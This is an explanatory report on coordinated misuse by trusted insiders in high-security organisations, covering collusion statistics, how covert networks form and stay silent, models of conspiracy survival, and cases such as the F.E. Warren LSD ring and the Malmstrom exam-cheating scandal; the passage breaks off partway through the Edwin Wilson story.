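# Monitoring Coordinated Misuse by Trusted Insiders in High-Security Organisations

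## Trusted insiders and how often they act together

An insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access to an organisation will use that access to harm it. Banks, armies, intelligence agencies and nuclear plants face this risk because they cannot work without giving some people keys, passwords or codes. The harm can be theft, fraud, sabotage, espionage or violence. The US Insider Threat Task Force's definition, quoted in Schouten (2019), covers both unwitting and deliberate harm. Coordinated misuse is misuse by several insiders acting together. It is harder to stop than misuse by one person because most safeguards depend at some point on one trusted person noticing or blocking what another does.

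An insider is any person or automated system with authorised access to an organisation's premises, systems or information. *Potential Threat to Licensed Nuclear Activities from Insiders*, a 1980 study by Mullen, Davidson and Jones for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), counted employees, owners, contractors, consultants, vendors, unescorted visitors and cleaners as insiders. Software is also an insider when it has its own credentials, as an AI agent with administrator rights does. Insiders differ from burglars in having "access, authority and knowledge", a phrase Camp and Williams take from the International Atomic Energy Agency in *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*.

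Some insiders also have privileged access, meaning they can change, copy or destroy things that ordinary staff cannot, or alter the records of such acts. Examples include a guard who controls the alarms and a database administrator who can edit the logs.

A private network is a group of insiders who coordinate misuse through relationships or channels that the organisation has not approved. Friends at work become a private network only when they use the friendship for that purpose. Collusion means two or more people cooperating to defeat a control meant to stop each of them. A clerk who raises a false payment and the manager who signs it off are colluding, but two clerks who steal separately from the same till are not. In crime statistics, the word has a looser meaning that covers any scheme with more than one participant, even if one is an outside supplier, and this affects the numbers considerably.

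The phrase "informal sanctioning" is ambiguous because to sanction can mean to permit or to punish. It can refer to tacit approval or tolerance from superiors, as when a manager knows that staff skip the inventory count and does nothing about it. It can also refer to peer enforcement, in which the group punishes members or bystanders who might report misuse. *Insider Crime* (Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues, 1990), a RAND study for the US Department of Energy, describes a ring of airline baggage handlers who smuggled cocaine and intimidated co-workers who had heard about it into keeping quiet. A network can benefit from both kinds of sanctioning, since tacit approval makes misuse safer for those who commit it and peer enforcement makes reporting more dangerous for everyone else.

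### What a standard programme assumes

Most large security organisations run some kind of insider-threat programme, and in the United States Executive Order 13587 required every executive agency to set one up, according to Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Insider Threats*. The usual programme has four parts. Vetting checks a person's past before hiring, and sometimes again later. Access limits confine people to the rooms, files and systems that their jobs require. Activity monitoring looks for changes in behaviour or odd use of a system, and reporting schemes ask colleagues to pass on their worries. All four are designed around individuals. Vetting covers one person's history, and monitoring compares a worker's behaviour with their own past behaviour or with what is normal among staff. Reporting schemes depend on colleagues who are not themselves involved, and access limits work only while the people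 who hold the other necessary access stay honest.

The same assumption appears in formal plans. Nuclear regulators define a "design basis threat", the adversary that a site must be able to defeat. Mullen and colleagues describe the American version of 1980, which for theft of weapons-usable material included a conspiracy between individuals in any position. For sabotage, it included a single insider, or an outside attack with help from one knowledgeable insider. More than thirty years later, Bunn and Sagan (2014) found in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that many nuclear security systems still planned for only one insider.

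### How common collusion is

The largest recent count comes from *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. It covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The perpetrator acted alone in 51% of cases, with a median loss of $55,000. Two people took part in 18%, with a median loss of $125,000, and three or more in 31%, with a median loss of $324,000.

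Larger groups may take more because they can get past more controls. ACFE favours this explanation, but it is probably incomplete. Owners and executives steal far more than ordinary employees (a median of $475,000 against $50,000), and a large scheme may need more people. The figures show that collusion is associated with larger losses, but not which causes the other.

Collusion between insiders was also less common in these cases than the headline figure of 49% suggests. When ACFE asked who else had taken part, other employees made up 48% of the answers, vendors 29%, customers 11% and others 12%. So in many of the collusive cases, a single employee was working with a supplier or a customer. Multiplying 49% by 48% gives a crude estimate that a second employee took part in roughly a quarter of all cases, assuming each scheme had only one kind of accomplice. The median loss where employees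 colluded with other employees was $200,000, lower than with vendors or customers but still more than three times the loss when people acted alone. Collusion rates also varied a lot by sector, with 62% of energy cases and 54% of technology cases involving collusion.

ACFE also found that 88% of the perpetrators had never been charged with or convicted of fraud, 6% had been charged but not convicted, and 4% had been convicted. Nearly all of them would have passed a criminal-record check. This is partly because employers often don't report fraud to the police. They referred 69% of cases to law enforcement in the 2008 edition and 54% in the latest one, and when an employer quietly dismisses a fraudster, the next employer has no record to find, as the association's research director explained in Security Management's *New Report Highlights Limitations of Relying on Background Screening* (2026).

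Vetting can still be useful, but the 88% figure doesn't show how many frauds it prevented, because the sample excludes applicants whom employers rejected after a check. The figure does limit how much confidence a clean record should give. An employer also cannot tell from a check at hiring what someone will do ten years later. Bunn and Sagan give the example of Leonid Smirnov, a trusted employee who had worked at a Russian nuclear plant for many years before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from it in 1992.

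The evidence on crimes at guarded facilities is older and much thinner. Bunn and Sagan put insider conspiracies at approximately 10% of the crimes in one database, citing the 1990 RAND study by Hoffman and colleagues, but the study's own figures are higher. It covers 62 crimes, including bank thefts, armoured-car robberies and the sabotage of fuel at a nuclear power plant. Lone insiders committed 18, insiders conspiring only with one another committed 12 (19%), and insiders working with outsiders committed 32. More than one insider took part in 8 of those 32, so at least two insiders were involved in 20 of the 62 crimes (32%). It is unclear how the 10% figure arose, and it is best treated as too low for this database.

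Mullen and colleagues had found a similar rate ten years earlier. They collected 115 insider crimes from settings roughly comparable to the nuclear industry and classed 34 as conspiracies. They also graded each site's security and found that collusion was more common where security was better. At the 45 strongly guarded sites, 18 of the crimes (40%) were conspiracies, compared with 16 (23%) at the other 70. A plausible reason is that one person can rob a weakly guarded site but needs help to rob a strongly guarded one. With samples this small, though, the difference could be due to chance. They also found that thieves who had passed a full background investigation tended to act alone, which complicates the pattern.

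| Study | What counts as acting together | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| ACFE | Any accomplice | 49% |
| ACFE | Another employee (rough estimate) | about 24% |
| Hoffman and colleagues | Any accomplice | 71% |
| Hoffman and colleagues | At least two insiders, with or without outsiders | 32% |
| Hoffman and colleagues | Insiders only | 19% |
| Mullen and colleagues | Conspiracy, which may include outsiders | 30% |
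| Mullen and colleagues | The same, at strongly guarded sites | 40% |

In 2014 Matthew Bunn and Eben Harrell surveyed nuclear security specialists from most of the countries that hold highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Bunn and Sagan report that most respondents called a single insider a highly credible threat, but none said the same of multiple insiders, and only a few called them even "somewhat credible". The survey measured belief, and the specialists may well have had their own carefully screened staff in mind. Insiders had already conspired by then. Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards conspired to kill her in 1984, and in 1998 a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb.

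### Why the figures differ

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from definitions. The 49% figure for fraud includes collusion with suppliers and customers, while the 10% figure for guarded facilities excludes outsiders, so comparing them makes collusion look far more common in fraud. When both figures count any accomplice, collusion is more common in the guarded-facility crimes. The two rates are fairly close, at about 24% and 32%, when they cover only crimes with a second insider.

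The crimes also differ. Fraud often requires a second party. A supplier cannot pay a kickback unless an employee takes it, and more than half of the corruption cases in the ACFE data had several perpetrators. A guard can steal cash without help. Hoffman and colleagues found that most of the crimes they studied took little planning and exploited ordinary access where security had grown lax. They also stressed that none of the organisations had security equal to that of a nuclear facility, so applying their percentages to one involves a guess. If the pattern across strong and weak sites in the 1980 study is real, the estimate for a nuclear facility should probably be higher.

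ACFE invited certified examiners to describe the single largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and could use 2,402 of the 10,276 responses. Collusive frauds tend to be bigger, so asking for the largest case overrepresents them, and the true share among all frauds is likely to be lower than 49%. The sample also leans towards the United States and Canada, which supplied 43% of the cases and had a lower rate of collusion than most other regions.

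Hoffman and colleagues chose crimes that resembled a possible attack on a nuclear programme. They began with 97 and rejected 22, mostly because the public record was too thin or the crime remained unsolved. They lost 13 more because the victims, mostly banks and armoured-car companies worried about bad publicity, would not cooperate. The researchers warned that the remaining 62 do not represent all conspiracies.

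All of these studies are also limited to detected crimes. Mullen and colleagues cautioned that insiders who were never caught may differ in kind from those whom investigators identified. This bias could make collusion look either rarer or more common than it is. A group can hide its work better than one person can, because one member can alter a record while another approves it. But a group also contains more people who might talk, and tips expose more frauds than any other method.

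Differences in detection alone could produce gaps as wide as most of those between the studies. Let *c* be the true share of insider crimes that involve collusion, and let *d*, which nobody has measured, be the chance of catching a colluding group divided by the chance of catching a loner. The share of collusion among known cases is then *cd* / (*cd* + 1 − *c*). Suppose that *c* is 30%. Collusion will make up about 18% of known cases if investigators catch groups half as often as loners, and about 46% if they catch groups twice as often. Five of the seven percentages in the table fall inside that range.

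The percentages describe how known offenders behaved. They are not base rates, which would be the share of all people or pairs who are guilty. Mullen and colleagues similarly distinguished the chance that a malicious insider has some characteristic from the chance that a person with that characteristic is malicious. Even if a third of insider crimes involved two or more insiders, that would not be a reason to suspect any given pair of colleagues.

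Records can also undercount the people involved in a case. Investigators may identify one member of a group and close the case. They identified nobody after the sabotage of the Doel 4 nuclear plant in Belgium, so it is still unknown whether one person did it or several. The counts also leave out people who knew and did nothing. Camp and Williams examined seven nuclear and radiological cases, and only one involved several insiders working together. That group, at the Elektrokhimpribor plant in Russia, ranged from the director of isotope production to technicians. In two of the seven cases, however, people at the facility knew what was going on and did not report it, either because someone had coerced them or because they excused it. At Elektrokhimpribor, workers explained that their colleagues had no other way to make money.

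## How a private network forms and keeps its members silent

Insiders who want to misuse their access together need some idea of how a colleague will react before they reveal anything, because anyone they approach may refuse and report them. Once the group forms, any member can expose it by confessing, boasting or being careless. Most research on how secret groups handle these problems concerns price-fixing rings, drug dealers, terrorist cells and underground political movements, so applying it to guards or system administrators takes some inference.

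A recruiter often starts by asking a small favour of someone they already trust. Shared guilt then ties the helper to the group. As the group grows, members divide the work, move their conversations to private channels and put pressure on anyone who might talk. Not every group goes through all of these stages.

### Recruitment through existing ties

Members of a secret group must trust one another to keep quiet. Georg Simmel, a German sociologist who wrote about secret societies in 1906, thought this kind of trust was unusually hard to check. People show courage or competence in what they do, but one careless moment can undo years of discretion. A recruiter at least knows something about the past of a friend or relative, and if that person has kept awkward secrets before, the recruiter has some reason to think he will keep this one.

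In 1981, the sociologist Bonnie Erickson compared several secret societies, including the prisoners' underground at Auschwitz and a network of marijuana users in Cheltenham, England. *Covert networks* (Oliver, 2014), a review of this research, names Erickson as the source of the widely repeated idea that secret groups grow out of existing relationships. Erickson also found that central control over recruitment produced a centralised network, as at Auschwitz, and looser control produced a decentralised one, as among the marijuana users. If the pattern holds in workplaces, how one known member joined could help an investigator guess who else is involved. Someone the leader picked may know only the leader, while someone a friend brought in probably knows a chain of friends.

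The evidence for all this is weak. Oliver concluded that nobody had properly tested the theories of recruitment. Other routes into a network also exist. One study of the networks that helped Jews during the Holocaust found that some ties began with a referral and others began when people made contact on their own initiative. Prior ties are easy to find in hindsight because most people in a workplace have them. To show that friendship leads to recruitment, a researcher would need to compare members with colleagues who had the same friendships but never joined.

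Existing ties also help a group hide. Simmel pointed out that members of a secret society can deal with one another openly every day, because they are hiding the society and not the fact that they know each other. Two guards on the same shift have ordinary reasons to talk, text and drink together, so a record of their contact is weak evidence of collusion by itself.

### From a small favour to shared guilt

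A recruiter's first request can look like ordinary help. *Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Intel 471, a company that monitors criminal forums, found criminals selling routine acts such as looking up a record, resetting an account or approving a transaction. A recruiter who asks a colleague for one of these learns whether the colleague will bend a rule, and can claim the request was a misunderstanding if the colleague objects.

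Someone who grants a first request then has something to hide, because reporting a second would mean explaining why he granted the first. Each further act makes the consequences of confessing worse, so a person who would have reported the group in its first week may protect it a year later. Paolo Campana and Federico Varese studied an extreme form of this in violent criminal groups. In Oliver's summary, people who commit violence together are bound by what they know about each other, and the need to hide it cuts them off from everyone else. Shared theft or fraud should have a similar but weaker effect. The bond depends on members facing serious consequences if they confess, which is why some authorities offer leniency to those who do.

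Simmel also noticed that people enjoy knowing something that others don't, and that they get a similar pleasure from revealing it. This may help explain why members sometimes expose a group when they have nothing else to gain.

### Roles and channels

Dividing the work limits how much any one member can reveal. Simmel described the Omladina, a Czech secret society exposed at a trial in 1893. Each cell leader chose four members, who knew one another but not the members of other cells. An ordinary member who confessed could therefore name only a few people.

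Groups of colleagues are rarely this methodical. Oliver warns against describing secret networks as if somebody had designed them, since members can seldom see the whole network. Researchers disagree about how far members specialise. One study of organised crime in the Netherlands over eight years found that members did not specialise.

In a 1993 study, one of the most detailed of communication inside a conspiracy, Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner examined three price-fixing rings among American makers of heavy electrical equipment in the 1950s, covering switchgear, transformers and turbines. For each ring they measured density, the share of possible pairs of participants who communicated directly. A group of ten has 45 possible pairs, so if 15 of them are in touch, the density is 33%. Many theorists had expected secret groups to have very low density. Baker and Faulkner found densities of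 23.3%, 32.4% and 35.5%, and took this as evidence against the theory. Oliver is more cautious, because researchers don't agree on what counts as sparse and most ordinary social networks are sparse too.

Their finding about centralisation was more surprising. According to OpenScienceASAP's *Review of "The Social Organization of Conspiracy"*, the rings reversed the pattern suggested by research on lawful businesses, in which complicated work runs best when decentralised and simple work suits a hierarchy. The turbine ring was the most centralised of the three, even though turbine prices involved difficult and ambiguous decisions. Switchgear and transformer orders were more routine, and those rings largely ran themselves, with a buffer between senior and junior participants.

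Baker and Faulkner then looked at who was found guilty. The strongest predictor was being central to the communication, followed by belonging to a decentralised ring. Top executives were more likely to be found guilty if they took part in the centralised turbine ring, and so were middle managers in general. Using intermediaries seems to protect the people above them at the expense of those who do the talking. But the study covered only three rings in one industry, and their members came from rival firms and needed an excuse to meet, which colleagues don't.

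Other secret groups have had different shapes. Ponce and Roldán (2017), in *How a cartel operates*, used European Commission data to reconstruct a price-fixing cartel in graphite electrodes. Its network was decentralised and low in density, and senior participants played a key part in organising meetings. Crossley, Edwards and colleagues, in *Covert social movement networks and the secrecy-efficiency trade off*, tested similar ideas on Britain's suffragettes, using a Home Office list of 1,992 court appearances. According to Oliver, the data on shared arrests and imprisonment supported a fall in density and centralisation as the need for secrecy grew. Because these results are mixed, no single network shape can be used to identify collusion.

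A group that talks in person or on personal phones leaves little evidence on the employer's systems, so investigators may have to rely on members' own recordings and testimony, as they did at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming.

### Pressure on members and bystanders

Peer enforcement ranges from intimidation, as among the baggage handlers in the RAND study, to mild pressure. In the research that Oliver reviews, force or the threat of it also stops members from breaking away. Simmel took oaths and threats for granted and was more interested in how belonging to a group helps people keep a secret. He thought that isolated people who shared a secret would soon reveal it, and that a group strengthened each member against the temptation. A member may keep quiet because he fears the others, or because they are his friends and speaking up would send them to prison.

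Threats are risky for the group because a bystander who had only a vague suspicion learns that there is something to report and gains a grievance. Intimidation probably works best where the bystander doubts that management would act on a report or protect the person who made it. A group whose members like each other may never need to use threats.

### The drug ring at F.E. Warren

The 90th Missile Wing, based at F.E. Warren, operated a third of America's 400 Minuteman III nuclear missiles in 2018. In 2015 and 2016 a group of airmen at the base bought, shared and took LSD, and some also used cocaine and ecstasy. Most belonged to two squadrons that guarded the weapons and the missile complex. The Associated Press (AP) obtained transcripts of seven courts martial through freedom-of-information requests, and its 2018 report appears in CBS News' *Security Troops At Nuclear Missile Base Took LSD*.

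The alleged leader, Airman 1st Class Nickolos Harris, got his drugs from civilians. From the spring of 2015 he distributed LSD to fellow airmen at parties in Denver and elsewhere. At a gathering in a Cheyenne apartment late that year, he gave inexperienced members rules, the first of which was "No social media at all." Investigators later obtained a video of the speech. In February 2016 another member recorded part of an LSD session at a state park, and the transcript became part of the court records.

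The ring went undetected for months despite the base's safeguards. The Pentagon had dropped LSD from its standard drug tests in December 2006, after finding only four positives among 2.1 million specimens in three years. That was reasonable given so few positives, but it meant routine tests could not detect the drug. Vetting also failed in at least one case. Airman Basic Kyle Morrison had used LSD at school, which could have disqualified him, and testified that his recruiter had told him to lie about it. Senior visitors noticed nothing either. One month before the investigation became public, Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, came to check on efforts to fix earlier problems in the missile force and watched Harris's squadron demonstrate how to retake a captured silo.

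In March 2016, one member posted a Snapchat video of himself smoking marijuana, which led investigators to the others. They summoned Morrison, who confessed and became an informant. The Air Force said his cooperation produced admissible evidence against ten other airmen. Another member, Devin Hagarty, texted his mother that he loved her, switched off his phone and fled to Mexico, but later gave himself up. The Air Force disciplined 14 airmen. Courts martial convicted six of them of using or distributing LSD and acquitted two more. Three other suspects never faced charges. Harris received 12 months in jail, Hagarty 13 months and Morrison five. Harris and Morrison avoided punitive discharges through pretrial agreements.

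AP's report mentions no threats and no colleague who came forward before the video. Friendship and shared guilt may have been enough to keep members silent. Airman 1st Class Tommy Ashworth testified that he thought he might die the first time he took LSD, in the summer of 2015, yet he took it twice more. To report the others, he would have had to admit his own offence.

The case is better evidence about silence than about sabotage. The Air Force accused nobody of using drugs on duty, and the members did not tamper with the weapons, though Morrison admitted he could not have responded to an emergency recall while on LSD. Colleagues who tolerate off-duty drug use might well report a plan to steal a warhead, so the case doesn't show that a more dangerous ring would have lasted as long.

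### The arithmetic of silence

A simple formula shows how much group size matters. Suppose that each of *N* people exposes the group with probability *p* in any year, independently of the others. The chance that the group stays hidden for *t* years is

(1 − *p*)^(*N* × *t*)

If each person who knows about the misuse has a 1% chance per year of exposing it, deliberately or by accident, a group of four keeps it secret for two years with probability 0.99^8, or 92%. For a group of ninety, roughly the size of the exam-cheating ring among missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base, the probability is 0.99^180, or 16%. The group size should include bystanders who know about the misuse. The 1% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured this rate for insiders.

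On these assumptions, 14 airmen had an 87% chance of staying hidden for a year, so it is unsurprising that the F.E. Warren ring survived from spring 2015 to March 2016. A group of four would take about 17 years to reach a 50% chance of exposure.

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) presents the best-known model of this kind, developed to test claims such as a faked moon landing. Grimes concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable, but this finding is of little use to an employer concerned about a ring of five.

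*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper by Grimes, shows that he also calculated survival slightly differently. He took the chance that at least one person leaks in a unit of time, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, and used it as a constant rate of failure. With a constant number of members, survival is then exp(−*t* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*]). Four people still have a 92% chance of keeping the secret for two years, but ninety have a 30% chance instead of 16%. The results differ because a probability cannot exceed 1, whereas the rate of leaks in a very large group can. If the unit of time is a year, his formula gives even a conspiracy of unlimited size a 37% chance of lasting its first year. It therefore understates how fragile large groups are, if their members act independently.

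Critics found other faults. Grimes acknowledged in *Correction* (2016), published five weeks after the original, that his equations were wrong when the number of conspirators changes, but he maintained that his conclusions stood. One commenter in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) called the values he put into the model "completely unsupportable". Another, Richard Tol, pointed out that statisticians had published survival models with changing probabilities as early as 1972.

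The values are the more serious problem. The Correspondent's *How long does it take for a conspiracy to come out* lists the three cases Grimes used: the US National Security Agency surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed, the Tuskegee syphilis study and the FBI's dubious forensic work. All three came to light, and a leak rate estimated from exposed secrets will tend to be too high for secrets in general. Nobody can count the secrets that are still safe. Grimes said he had been generous about people's ability to keep quiet, but *Do conspiracies tend to fail?*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Episteme*, argues that his case does not succeed and that at least some types of conspiracy do not tend to fail.

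Both formulas also treat members as independent, which loyalty and fear make unrealistic. Members of a group share friendships, a bully and an opinion of management, so if one of them keeps quiet, the others probably will too. Suppose that in half of all groups these pressures are so strong that nobody ever talks, and that in the other half each person exposes the group with probability 2% a year. The average is still 1%. About 93% of the four-person groups would survive two years, almost the same as before, but so would 51% of the ninety-person groups.

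| Assumption | 4 people, 2 years | 90 people, 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| Independent members, *p* = 1% | 92% | 16% |
| Grimes's formula, *p* = 1% | 92% | 30% |
| Half of groups never talk, *p* = 2% in the rest | 93% | 51% |
| Independent members, *p* = 1%, half of exposures ignored | 96% | 41% |

In the mixed case, a group's survival also suggests that its members will stay quiet. Grimes assumed that the process is memoryless, so a group that has kept quiet for ten years is as likely to leak tomorrow as a new one of the same size. But if some groups are more likely to leak than others, those groups are exposed first. Of the ninety-person groups still hidden after two years in this example, about 97% would be groups in which nobody ever talks. An employer who waits for such a group to expose itself will probably wait a long time.

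The last row covers a different weakness: supervisors who ignore leaks. A leak ends a group only if somebody acts on it. If supervisors ignore half of all leaks, the effective probability of a leak falls from 1% to 0.5% per person, and a ninety-person group's chance of lasting two years rises from 16% to 41%.

Dependence can also work against a group. When one member is caught, the others have reason to confess before somebody else does. Morrison's cooperation led to evidence against ten people. Simmel observed that the first discovery often destroys a society whose existence was secret. The formula gives the time until the first leak, and after that, close ties can help investigators find the other members.

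### Outsiders who recruit through brokers

Outsiders who want an insider's help usually have no friendship to build on, but criminal marketplaces offer a substitute. In Intel 471's 2026 study, as Pogorelec describes it, recruiters posted public offers, approached chosen employees and paid brokers or referrers to find people. Some cultivated a relationship over time, and others looked for accomplices who would apply for a job at the target. Recruiters also used or proposed staged payments, checks on identity or access, and escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides deliver. ITPro's *The easiest way into a company isn't always through a vulnerability anymore* reports similar findings from the security firm TrendAI, including referral bonuses. Escrow lets strangers do business without the trust that Simmel thought a secret society needed, but it doesn't stop either side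 from talking afterwards.

Of the 85 records Intel 471 analysed, 45 were attempts to recruit, 15 claimed some insider capability and 12 advertised services that relied on an insider. Transport appeared in 19 leads, more than any other industry, followed by technology with 17 and telecommunications with 15. Pogorelec notes that these counts don't measure how common insider threats are in each industry.

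It is also unclear who usually makes contact first. An earlier Intel 471 count, reported in Help Net Security's *Threat actors are recruiting the people who hold cloud logins* (2026), found 41 posts in 2025. Of these, 19 sought an insider, 14 claimed to have one already, and only two came from people claiming to be insiders. Flashpoint, another security firm, counted 12,653 posts between July 2025 and July 2026, and TechRadar's *Are employees to blame for rise in insider access threats?* puts the share from insiders selling their own access at 75%. The two firms probably searched different places and classified posts differently. Both sell security services, and a post on a criminal forum may be a lie meant to cheat a buyer.

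There is even less evidence about high-security organisations. Government insiders appeared only occasionally in TrendAI's research. TrendAI's *What cybercriminals look for in corporate insiders* suggests that this may be because buyers doubt such offers, demand is low, or recruitment moves to private channels. Only the last explanation would mean that a serious problem is missing from the public posts, and the posts cannot show which explanation is right. They also do not show how often an employee recruited by a broker goes on to recruit a colleague, which is how a deal with an outsider could grow into a private network.

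## How tacit approval gives a network cover

A private network has less to hide when colleagues believe that somebody senior allows what it is doing. Suppose a storeroom clerk sees a guard carry out a box without signing for it. The guard's supervisor may have stopped enforcing the signature rule because it slowed everyone down. The guard may have told the clerk that a secret project needs the box, but be stealing it. Or a senior officer may really have told the guard to move the box without leaving a record. In each case the clerk sees a trusted colleague break a written rule without looking worried.

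Tacit approval includes cases where a supervisor tolerates a shortcut or an officer gives an instruction off the record. A thief who invents a secret project is only pretending to have approval. An investigator who confuses these situations may let a thief go or punish a guard for obeying an order.

### Shortcuts that superiors tolerate

People seldom report a shortcut that their boss already knows about, because the report would probably go to the same boss and anyone who has worked in the unit for long has taken the shortcut too. Investigators hesitate because the accused can truthfully reply that everybody did it and that supervisors knew. Punishing one person then looks arbitrary, and punishing everyone may leave the unit without staff. The shortcut can also hide theft, because if half the guards skip the signature to save time, a missing signature no longer singles out those who skip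 it to steal.

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, describes how a group can drift into this position. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, although the design allowed for no damage. Engineers and managers took each safe return as evidence that a little damage was acceptable. They then judged slightly worse damage against the last flight instead of the original design. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People repeatedly depart from a standard, nothing terrible happens, and the departure becomes the new standard without anyone having to decide to take a serious risk.

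Vaughan's idea explains how some shortcuts become tolerated. It fits false claims and off-the-record orders less well, because somebody involved usually knows that the act breaks a rule and wants to hide it. It also doesn't cover a supervisor who thinks a shortcut is wrong but tolerates it because it is convenient. A rough way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether people hid their actions from their own colleagues. The NASA engineers, for example, discussed the damaged seals openly in official reviews.

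### Exam cheating at Malmstrom

Missileers, the officers who operate America's land-based nuclear missiles, work in two-person crews. Until 2014 each missileer took three written tests a month, each with about 30 questions. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), the pass mark was 90%, but officers felt they had to score 100% every time, and in some cases promotions depended on the scores alone.

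*Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force* (Fujii-Takamoto, 2016), a serving officer's thesis that quotes the official investigation report at length, explains why test scores mattered so much. When a shift in the launch centre went well, nothing happened, so excellent crews and average ones looked the same. Test scores gave commanders an easy way to rank people. Commanders also wanted high averages to show their superiors that their units were ready for inspection.

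The demand for perfect scores was unreasonable even for officers who knew the material very well. An officer who answers each question correctly 99% of the time has a better than 99.9% chance of passing a 30-question test, because he can make three mistakes. But he has only a 40% chance (0.99^90) of perfect scores on all three tests in a month, and about a 1 in 50,000 chance of a perfect year. A commander who saw officers score 100% month after month had reason to question how they did it.

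Many officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana shared test answers. Investigators called the four junior officers at the centre of the exchange "librarians" (Burns, 2014, *Four 'librarians' at core of nuclear cheating ring*). The four sent answers by text message, including a photograph of a classified answer. Evidence from phones dated the cheating from November 2011 to November 2013. Lowther (2015), a member of the investigating team, says in *A year later* that nobody cheated in order to pass. The officers wanted perfect scores, which helped their careers and kept them out of trouble.

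The Air Force eventually implicated 100 officers and cleared nine. The other 91 were nearly half of the roughly 190 launch officers at the base, a figure from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom*. The main investigation examined 88 cases and upheld 79. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* gives the breakdown:

| What the officer did | Officers |
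|---|---|
| Sent and received answers | 28 |
| Sent answers | 4 |
| Asked for answers and got them | 9 |
| Received answers | 30 |
| Asked for answers but did not get them | 3 |
| Knew and did not report it | 5 |

The last figure is probably too low. A phone search finds people who exchanged answers more easily than people who merely heard about it.

Nobody reported the cheating ring. Investigators discovered it while looking into drug use by two officers at Edwards Air Force Base in California, when they followed the officers' text messages to missileers at Malmstrom and found test material on the missileers' phones. When the Air Force questioned the rest of the Malmstrom crews, 17 more officers admitted that they had at least known about shared material, according to DVIDS, the US military's news service. The investigators acknowledged that the cheating might never have surfaced without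 the drug inquiry, according to Newstalk KGVO's *nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*. Ordinary oversight had missed it. In April 2013, while the cheating was under way, a Pentagon advisory group called the nuclear Air Force "thoroughly professional, disciplined", according to PBS NewsHour's *cheating nuclear force rated thoroughly professional 2013*.

The investigators concluded that no commanders had taken part in the cheating or known about its specific forms. They also found that leaders had pressed for high scores "while tacitly condoning" efforts to "take care of" weaker crew members. In their survey of missileers, 60.2% agreed to some extent that squadron leaders had been aware of improper behaviour, and another 10.4% declined to answer, according to the Associated Press' *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*. The survey measured what junior officers believed,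 at a time when they had good reason to blame their bosses. Still, its results are compatible with the investigators' conclusion, because a commander could know that experienced officers helped new ones with the tests and deliberately avoid learning how.

Other evidence in Fujii-Takamoto's account supports the finding of tolerance. Instructors at the missile training school had led some students to expect help on tests once they reached their bases. Senior leaders stayed out of the test room because they thought their presence was disruptive, and officers could bring phones in. The leaders also took each test together beforehand to check that it was fair, which looked to the crews like leaders helping one another.

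Normalisation explains part of this. Crews worked as a team in the launch centre, so helping a partner with a test could seem like teamwork. The investigators wrote that mixed messages had blurred the line between acceptable help and cheating. A photograph of a classified answer is harder to mistake for teamwork, but the librarians may have relied on a habit of helping that most of their colleagues thought harmless.

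The general in charge of the nuclear force put more weight on the four librarians, saying the incident would probably never have happened without them. Fujii-Takamoto doubts this, pointing to the other 85 cases. A retired officer quoted by the Associated Press noted that three-quarters of the accused were lieutenants, who had more likely adopted the habit than invented it. The Air Force asked every missileer at the other two missile bases about compromised tests, and nobody admitted knowing of any. But it made no general search of phones at those bases, and nobody at Malmstrom had come forward in two years either. The lack of admissions is therefore weak evidence that tests at the other bases were not compromised.

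The Air Force removed nine commanders and other leaders at Malmstrom, and the colonel in charge of the wing resigned. By early 2015, 16 of the accused officers had lost pay and received reprimands, and most of the others had received milder administrative action, according to Lowther. Nobody above the wing was punished, although the investigators had found fault at higher levels.

The Air Force changed the tests quickly. It first made them pass/fail, so that a score of 100% no longer earned anything, and then replaced the monthly tests with an extra launch-simulator session where crews could make mistakes without losing their duties. It moved instructors back into the squadrons and added two mid-level officers to each squadron, to close the gap between young crews and their commanders. It also moved $160 million into the missile force and funded 1,102 extra posts. Lowther found these reforms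 well advanced when he returned to the bases a year later. But he interviewed people about morale and the pace of change, so his findings don't show whether officers had stopped sharing answers. The pass/fail rule is probably the most useful reform for other employers to copy, because it removed the gap between the written standard and the one commanders rewarded.

### Claims of hidden authority

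An insider who claims to be acting on secret orders gives colleagues a reason to keep quiet other than fear or friendship. Asking questions might expose a real operation, and secrecy rules forbid it. Odd behaviour doesn't show whether the claim is true, because real intelligence work also involves front companies and unexplained cash. An investigator can ask the agency concerned, but it might deny a real operation as readily as a false one.

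Edwin Wilson benefited from all of this. He worked for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) from 1955 to 1971, mostly undercover, and then for a secret Navy intelligence unit until 1976. Both employers had him run front companies. With a partner, Frank Terpil, he also sold weapons, explosives and training to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya.

*The Qaddafi Connection* (Hersh, 1981) tells the story largely through Kevin Mulcahy, a former CIA computer expert who joined Wilson's business. In 1976 Mulcahy found orders for machine guns and silencers bound for an arms dealer in Zambia. He telephoned the FBI, then showed copies of the orders to the federal firearms bureau. Officials told him that the sale was legal and that they had nothing against his partners. Mulcahy concluded that Wilson must be working for the CIA.

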